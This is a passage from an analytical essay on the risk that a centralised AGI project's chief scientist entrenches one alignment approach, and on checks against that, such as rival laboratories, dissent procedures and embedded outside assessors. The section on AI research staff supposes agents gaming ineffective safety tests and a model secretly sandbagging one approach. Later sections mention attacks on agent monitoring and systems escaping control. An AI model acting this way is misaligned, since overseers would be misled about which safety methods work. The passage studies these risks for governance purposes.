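A single leadership could also reduce its 30 per cent chance of losing the better approach. If it kept its second choice going half the time, that chance would fall to 15 per cent, the same as for the five groups that share a view half the time.

The example treats an approach as saved if any group keeps it, even one too small to make it work. Suppose the single project would have an 80 per cent chance of succeeding with the better approach. It keeps that approach 70 per cent of the time, so it succeeds with it 56 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance that at least one of five smaller groups succeeds, assuming that the groups that keep the approach succeed or fail independently.

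| Chance that one small group succeeds if it keeps the better approach | Five independent groups | Five groups that share a view half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 30% |
| 20% | 53% | 50% |
| 40% | 81% | 73% |

The single project's 56 per cent is better than the figures in the first two rows and worse than the figure in the third. Separate groups are therefore an advantage only if each can get enough computing power and staff to have a fair chance on its own. Small groups would do better than the table shows if they shared what they learned, though sharing would also make their views more alike.

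More groups also mean more chances for an accident. If each of the five groups had an independent 5 per cent chance of building a system that escaped human control, the chance of at least one escape would be 23 per cent. A single project would create only one such chance, though its risk might be higher or lower than that of any one group.

The example also leaves out time. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly so that it can slow down when the work becomes dangerous, and thinks that pausing for even a few months at a time could be very valuable. Time is especially important for a neglected approach. Five companies racing one another might all intend to test a promising idea and never do it, whereas a monopoly could wait for the result. Whether it would wait depends on its leadership and on whether another country was close behind.

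### AI systems as research staff

The number of research groups may matter less once AI systems do much of the research. Altman and Pachocki expected that by March 2028 AI systems might be doing a significant share of OpenAI's research alongside its staff, and they believed alignment could not progress enough without such help. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists among the company's main goals an automated AI researcher that would work with people on the alignment problem. A directed project would presumably want one too, and could run many copies of it.

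Ten thousand copies of one model would all have learned from the same data in the same way, so they would be more likely than ten thousand people from different universities to all overlook the same flaw. In the earlier example of 25 colleagues who were each right 70 per cent of the time, a majority vote was wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time because their errors were independent. If the 25 were copies that always gave the same answer, the vote would be wrong 30 per cent of the time. Real copies do disagree, since they get different instructions and their answers vary at random, but chance variation may not reveal a mistake that comes from their shared training.

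The leadership would also have trained the AI model whose copies made up its research staff. If the training rewarded what the leadership considered good research, the model might learn to prefer the leadership's approach, even if nobody intended this, and every copy would start with that preference. A chief scientist can hire people who agree with her, but some of them will change their minds and a few will tell her so.

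AI agents might also pick up bad habits from one another, in which case adding more agents would not add independent checks. If a few agents found a way to make an ineffective safety method pass its tests, others might copy them, and the method would then look better as the project assigned more agents to it.

The quality of research done by AI models might also depend on the subject. If a model secretly put less effort into one approach to alignment than into others, the project's leadership could mistake the poor results for evidence against that approach.

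However, AI staff could also make research more varied. A copy of an AI model has no career to protect, so a chief scientist could assign a thousand copies to a subject that no ambitious young researcher would choose. If the project sold access to its models, a small outside group could do the same. And if AI research became cheap enough, the project's leaders might no longer have to choose between approaches.

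Computing power would still limit how many copies of the project's models could run and how many experiments they could do. When skilled people are scarce, they have some influence over what they work on, but if computing power became the only scarce resource, whoever allocated it would decide almost everything about the research. The project could reduce shared blind spots by using models from several developers, but if it had stopped frontier training elsewhere, its own models would soon be the only ones good enough for the job.

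### Which findings apply to an AGI project

The logic of the bandit problem applies most directly, because it does not depend on the subject of the research. A directed AGI project would also resemble the cases where early agreement did the most harm in Zollman's simulations and later tests of them, because only a few teams could run experiments on a frontier model and none of the main approaches is plainly better than the others. But the simulated researchers could test any approach they liked, while a researcher in a directed project who still believed in an unpopular approach would need permission to test it.

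The historical cases are harder to apply. The bomb project's leaders funded several methods and changed course quickly, but they had a measurement of plutonium that nobody could dispute for long, and alignment researchers do not yet have a test that clear. Japan's Fifth Generation project may be a closer comparison, since its planners chose a central idea before anyone could show whether it would work. However, they could not stop companies elsewhere from building other kinds of computer.

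Evidence on eminent scientists supports part of the European plan. Evolutionary biology departments recruited better people after an eminent scientist arrived, including people outside that scientist's subject. A famous Chief Scientist might likewise help a new institute compete with industry for researchers. The benefit would be smaller in a project with a monopoly, because researchers who wanted to work on frontier models would have to join it whoever was in charge.

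Funding studies probably understate how much an early refusal would matter in a directed project. In RoRI's data, narrow losers were almost as likely as narrow winners to win a later grant. A scientist who narrowly misses one grant can usually apply to another funder and may have colleagues who can lend her equipment. A team refused inside a directed project could apply only to the same leadership again, and without computing time it would have no new results to show. Nobody has measured the gap between winners and losers under those conditions.

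In the study of deaths among eminent life scientists, outsiders' papers rose by 8.6 per cent, but this figure cannot be used to estimate what would happen if the chief scientist of an AGI project left. It is an average over thousands of small subfields that outsiders could enter with a modest grant. Hardly any of the scientists who died had held official posts that let them keep people out. A chief scientist would have that power every day, so she might hold back more rival work than they did. Yet fewer newcomers might arrive after she left, because shared equipment may favour insiders more than it does in biology. Her deputies would already know how to use the computers and would have helped to write the rules for allocating time on them. If few outsiders arrived, this would be only weak evidence that she had not been holding anyone back, because they might never have had a chance to prepare.

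## Checks on a chief scientist's authority

The chief scientist of a directed AGI project would hold a lot of power, and her deputies might use it in the same way after she left. Governments could limit that power when they set up the project. Other organisations have tried rival laboratories, advisory committees, dissent procedures, fixed terms and protected budgets, and AI companies have recently let in outside assessors. Most of these checks make it easier to question a decision, but few give anybody the means to run an experiment that might prove it wrong.

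### A second laboratory

A rival laboratory limits a director's control over resources, because a researcher the director turns down can go to the rival. The United States tried this in nuclear weapons research. After the Second World War, only Los Alamos, which had built the first atomic bombs, designed nuclear weapons. The physicist Edward Teller wanted it to move faster on the hydrogen bomb, and he left in 1951 after its director, Norris Bradbury, chose somebody else to lead that work. Teller then campaigned for a second laboratory. Bradbury objected that it would split the few specialists between two places. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons, also resisted, but it gave way when the Air Force showed interest in a laboratory of its own.

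The new laboratory opened at Livermore, California, in September 1952, with about 75 staff and a 30-year-old director, Herbert York. Two months later Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device without Livermore's help. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled, and one left much of its steel tower standing. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced about a tenth of the predicted energy.

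Anyone judging Livermore by its results at that point might well have closed it. In 1956 Teller told a Navy study that Livermore could design a hydrogen warhead small enough for a submarine-launched missile. Los Alamos scientists thought this optimistic. Submarines went to sea with a Livermore warhead in 1960, although it later needed extensive repairs. A rival laboratory may need to be protected from closure for several years, despite early failures, before it produces useful work.

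Since the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, the two laboratories have also reviewed each other's judgements of ageing weapons, which neither can now explode. When there is no decisive test, as is largely true in alignment research, a second group with its own staff and computer programs may be the best way to find a mistake.

A rival laboratory is easy to weaken when it has the same funder. The AEC at first gave Livermore mostly supporting work, such as measurements at Los Alamos's tests, and Teller refused to join until the commission promised that Livermore could work on hydrogen bombs. The two laboratories also agreed about the physics and what they were trying to build. Two alignment laboratories could likewise compete fiercely for years without testing an assumption they shared.

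### Advisers without a vote

An outside advisory committee limits deference to a chief scientist by giving the people in charge a second expert opinion. The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, had nine distinguished members who held jobs elsewhere. After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to start an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb.

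The eight members who met that October unanimously advised against it. They doubted the existing design would work, and the programme would have used reactor time needed for ordinary atomic bombs. Six members thought the United States should never build a hydrogen bomb, which they feared might become "a weapon of genocide". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build one.

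Three of the five AEC commissioners agreed with the committee, but Commissioner Lewis Strauss wrote directly to President Truman in favour of the bomb, and military leaders and members of Congress also pressed Truman for it. In January 1950 he told the AEC to continue the work.

The committee was right about the design. Later in 1950, calculations by Fermi, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and others showed that it was very unlikely to work. But in early 1951 Ulam and Teller found a workable design, and the committee then supported developing it. If Truman had followed the committee's original advice, Ulam and Teller might have found that design later or not at all. York, the first director of Teller's laboratory, still argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the advice had been sound and that following it would not have endangered the country.

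Officials can defeat such a committee by ignoring it, appointing people who agree with them, or punishing its members. In 1954 the AEC withdrew Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing in which the charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Later advisers almost certainly saw this as a warning.

Advisers can also entrench a leader's approach. Oppenheimer's committee opposed the creation of Livermore, so one check was working against another. An AGI project's advisers would probably come from the same small field as its chief scientist, and might agree with her for reasons none of them had examined.

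### Revolt and mediation at the Human Brain Project

Researchers can sometimes force a change by refusing to cooperate. The European Union's Human Brain Project began in October 2013 with a plan to spend about €1 billion over ten years, much of it on technology for simulating the brain. The neuroscientist Henry Markram and two colleagues ran it as an executive committee. In spring 2014 the leaders dropped a group of cognition laboratories from the core of the project's next phase.

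That July around 150 neuroscientists published an open letter demanding an independent review of the project's science and management. About half of the project's money was meant to come from partner grants from national funders, and the signatories said they would not apply for those grants unless the European Commission acted. More than 700 people eventually signed. The project agreed to mediation under Wolfgang Marquardt, the head of the Jülich research centre in Germany.

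In early 2015 the project's board voted to dissolve the executive committee. Marquardt's report supported most of the criticisms and called for the project to bring cognitive research back and share control more widely. Katrin Amunts, a neuroanatomist at Jülich, became scientific director in 2016, and the project turned towards brain atlases and shared computing tools. These changes ended Markram's control over other people's research, but he continued with a separate simulation project in Switzerland.

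The revolt succeeded within about nine months because the protesters had their own laboratories and grants, and the project needed their help. Staff at an AGI project with a monopoly on frontier training would have much less bargaining power, and publishing a letter about secret work might be a crime. The leaders could also buy off a few critics before the rest had organised. Finding a neutral mediator would be hard too. Marquardt's centre belonged to the Human Brain Project and later supplied its scientific director. He was not necessarily biased, but most people who understood the dispute were connected to the project.

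### Authority to stop and a right to object

In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the space shuttle Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for military images of the damage, but managers decided the images were unnecessary. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. The accident investigation board concluded that the managers responsible for cost and schedule had too much control over safety requirements. It recommended an independent technical authority that would control those requirements and approve every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

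NASA set up such a system in 2005 and revised it the next year, giving much of the authority to the heads of its field centres. In June 2006 its chief engineer and head of safety opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had dealt with another source of loose foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the crew could shelter in the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

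Discovery returned safely, but this is weak evidence of who was right, since even a launch with a one-in-ten chance of disaster will usually succeed. The new system did require Griffin to put his decision to overrule two senior officials on the record and explain it. In 2003, the engineers' request never reached anyone at his level as a formal dispute.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lets less powerful employees challenge an agency position by submitting a written "differing professional opinion". A manager then appoints a small panel, including someone from a list the employee proposes. The panel reviews the dispute, and a senior official decides it. The employee can appeal the decision and ask the agency to publish the record.

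Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied earthquake faults could shake the plant more than its licence allowed, and that it should not operate until its owner had shown it was safe. The panel disagreed, the NRC rejected his appeal in 2014, and the plant stayed open. Peck got a detailed answer and a public record that other specialists could examine, but the agency he was criticising made the final decision.

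Managers can weaken both systems without abolishing them, by promoting people who rarely object or by treating every objection as a matter of judgement and overruling it. Some NRC employees who used the agency's dissent procedures have said that doing so harmed their careers, and others may have kept quiet as a result.

Neither system would do much to help a researcher who wanted to test a purely predictive AI system. A technical authority could not order a promising training run, only stop a dangerous one, and a dissent panel that agreed with her would still have no computers to give her. NASA's Engineering and Safety Center, founded after the Columbia accident, comes closer to what she needs because it has its own budget and can run tests that a programme's managers did not ask for.

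### Fixed terms of office

A fixed term limits how long one person controls resources. It may also encourage rivals, who can prepare for a date when somebody else will be in charge. Directors-general of CERN usually serve five years. Anthony Fauci directed the main American institute for research on infectious diseases for 38 years. A 2016 law gave directors of institutes like his five-year terms, but did not limit how many times a director could be reappointed.

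CERN approved its largest accelerator in 1994 and first sent a beam around it in 2008, under the third director-general to work on it. A long project can therefore survive regular changes of leader. Its direction may still stay the same, because each new leader inherits contracts, equipment and staff suited to the old plan.

How much a term limit helps depends on how independently the successor judges, so a chief scientist who can choose her successor largely defeats it. Suppose any chief scientist has a 30 per cent chance of wrongly dropping the better approach to alignment. If her successor judges independently, the chance that both drop it is 9 per cent. If the successor inherits her view half the time and judges independently otherwise, the chance is 19.5 per cent (0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 9).

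The length of the term is a bigger problem. A five-year term would be useless if the project made its most important decisions in the first three years, and the people who understood the abandoned approach might have found other work by the time it ended. A two-year term would end sooner, but it could push a leader towards research that gives quick results, which would most harm approaches that look poor at first.

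### Money that the chief scientist cannot move

A protected budget directly limits a chief scientist's control over resources. The NIH branch of the Human Genome Project reserved 3 per cent of its budget, and later 5 per cent, for studying the ethical, legal and social effects of genetics. The reserve supported a large body of research on the project's consequences, but it did not fund a rival way of reading the genome. An AGI project that protected 5 per cent for "safety" could similarly fund many careful studies of its chief scientist's approach without funding any alternative to it.

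AI has an example of such a promise failing. In July 2023 OpenAI's executives promised a new alignment team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured so far, but they kept control of the computers. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to that. OpenAI broke it up the same month, after both its leaders had left.

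Congress gave American nuclear weapons laboratories a firmer arrangement by telling the Department of Energy to let them spend between 5 and 7 per cent of their national security money on research they choose themselves. This protects unusual ideas from officials in Washington but not from the laboratory's own director. A similar rule for an AGI project would therefore have to name someone other than the chief scientist to choose the work and control the computers it runs on.

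Kitcher's example of 20 chemists, who can look for a molecule's structure with X-rays or with models, illustrates how much such a rule might help. Suppose the chief scientist would assign all 20 to X-rays, but a rule reserves four of them for models.

| Value of the neglected method | Chance of success without the rule | With four chemists reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Worthless | 52% | 48% |
| Half as promising as X-rays | 52% | 58% |
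| Twice as promising as X-rays | 26% | 44% |

The rule lowers the chance of success by four percentage points if the neglected method is worthless, and raises it by 18 if the chief scientist has backed the wrong method. The size of the share matters more if a method needs several people before it makes much progress. In Kitcher's second version of the problem, four chemists on the neglected method are nearly 12 times as likely to succeed as one working alone. A chief scientist could therefore follow the rule but defeat its purpose by keeping the share small or dividing it among many small projects.

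### Outside assessors in AI companies

AI companies have recently begun letting outside assessors work on their premises, which mainly limits a company's control over information about its own systems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model comes too late, because some of the worst dangers may arise while a company is training it or using it internally.

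METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has unusually broad access to Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were getting employee-like access. Six of them work in Anthropic's offices, using the company's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. But Anthropic can still require redactions.

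METR's first report under arrangements like these took staff equal to about two and a half full-time people, who worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures and METR's main finding, that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes the general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions.

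METR has also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A British parliamentary committee later asked Anthropic about the redactions. On 4 December 2026, White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the redacted information and accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify (White, 2026). The redactions may be justified, but members of parliament had to take METR's conclusions on trust.

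In November OpenAI made agreements with four groups, mostly for short pilot projects. The restrictions vary:

| Assessor | Subject | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and research | Anthropic can redact non-public information but cannot veto a report |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, though not just because a finding is unfavourable |
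| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of training by trial and reward | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Goodfire will publish some findings but reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

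Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. Under a rule quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks for an embedded assessment at OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. The unredacted findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee sits above the company's managers, although the Foundation's board largely overlaps with OpenAI's own.

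Critics told Huo that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to people the company had not approved in advance. An assessor who can speak only to approved employees is unlikely to hear from researchers whose proposals the leadership rejected.

### How companies could defeat their assessors

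A company can withdraw the access it gives to outside assessors. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. That conclusion is fair if a check must be able to stop the company from doing something, but it goes too far if publishing an unwelcome finding, as METR did, is enough.

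Payment is another weak point in outside evaluation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR takes no money for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the evaluation, though Anthropic says that pooled or government money would be better.

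Companies can also influence when assessors publish their findings. OpenAI wants time to fix problems first, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could use, but less so for a finding that the company's approach to alignment rests on a mistake, which nobody could fix in a few weeks.

Even a fully independent assessor may not know what to measure. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing is premature while there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies may have trained their models to do well on the existing tests. If assessors choose from those tests, they may miss the same problems as the people they are checking.

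Government evaluators would be harder to remove than private assessors. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place them inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The act would also create a regulator that could block dangerous models, a power no private assessor has. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. The public might still not learn much from the evaluators. Anthropic compares its own assessors to the supervisors who work inside banks, and those supervisors generally keep their reports confidential.

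If the AGI project belonged to the government, its evaluators might answer to the same ministers as its chief scientist. The US Atomic Energy Commission had this problem because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory role to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

### Judging a system and backing a rival

These assessors can only show that the favoured approach has a fault. They cannot give a rival approach money or frontier computing power. A METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research spent three weeks in 2026 attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reports that they found several new weaknesses. Such a finding could make a chief scientist doubt that monitoring is enough, but she might reasonably respond by repairing the monitors, because it would not show that a purely predictive system works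 any better.

METR has its own money. In six months it raised commitments of about $71 million, which it plans to spend on evaluations, risk assessments and investigations. It could in principle support an unpopular research programme, but would still need a company's permission to try the programme's methods on a frontier model.

Goodfire is a partial exception. It specialises in interpretability, which is itself an approach to alignment, and its work at OpenAI gives that approach access to frontier models. But OpenAI invited Goodfire because it already wanted the results, so an approach that the leadership considered worthless would not gain access this way.

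Giving assessors the job of defending rival approaches would also make them worse judges. If METR ran its own alignment programme, a company could dismiss its criticism as an attempt to win staff or money. It seems better for one group to find faults and another to fund alternatives, as long as the funders can see what the first group finds.

### What the checks reach and what they cost

The checks affect a chief scientist's four kinds of influence very unevenly:

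| Check | Control of information | Deference | Control of resources | Discouraged rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second laboratory | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Protected budget under separate control | Some | Some | Strong | Strong |
| Fixed term | Weak | Some | Some, after a delay | Some |
| Revolt and mediation | Weak | Strong | Some, if it succeeds | Weak beforehand |
| Advisory committee | Some | Strong | Weak | Weak |
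| Independent technical authority | Strong | Some | Power to stop work only | Weak |
| Dissent procedure | Some | Some | Weak | Weak |
| Outside assessors | Strong | Some | Weak | Weak |

These ratings are judgements based on a few cases, and they assume that each check works as intended. For example, a second laboratory would be weak in every column if its director owed his job to the chief scientist. The checks that are easiest to introduce mostly affect information and deference, but the entrenchment argument depends most on resources.

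The two strongest checks, a second laboratory and a protected budget, are also the most expensive. A second laboratory duplicates buildings, managers and support staff, and could leave both laboratories with too little computing power to train a frontier model. A protected budget costs less because the two approaches can share a data centre. But the chief scientist might still control the schedule, and rival work would tend to wait whenever the main programme had urgent work.

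Delay does the most harm when a foreign competitor is close behind, which is also when a leader is most likely to ignore objections. A technical authority's delays are the easiest to defend because they apply to particular decisions and allow time to look for a specific fault. A dissent procedure may cause little delay if work continues while the panel considers the objection, as it did at Diablo Canyon.

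Every outsider with access is another way for secrets to leak. In March 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public AI models, and in May others looked for weaknesses in its systems. METR (2026) believes none of them obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses. A second laboratory would be a much larger risk, because hundreds or thousands of people would know how to build the project's systems. A committee of nine or a team of six adds little to the number who already know, so fear of leaks is a poor reason for having no outside check.

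Shared authority can also leave nobody responsible. If a technical authority approves an exception and an accident follows, the project's leaders can blame the authority, while the authority can say that it relied on their data. Anthropic says that its assessors do not reduce its responsibility for its models, but a company could still point to a favourable report after something went wrong. Griffin's decision in 2006 is a better model, because two officials recorded their objections and one named person overruled them. A chief scientist who refused to fund a rival approach could likewise be required to write down her reasons and what result would change her mind.
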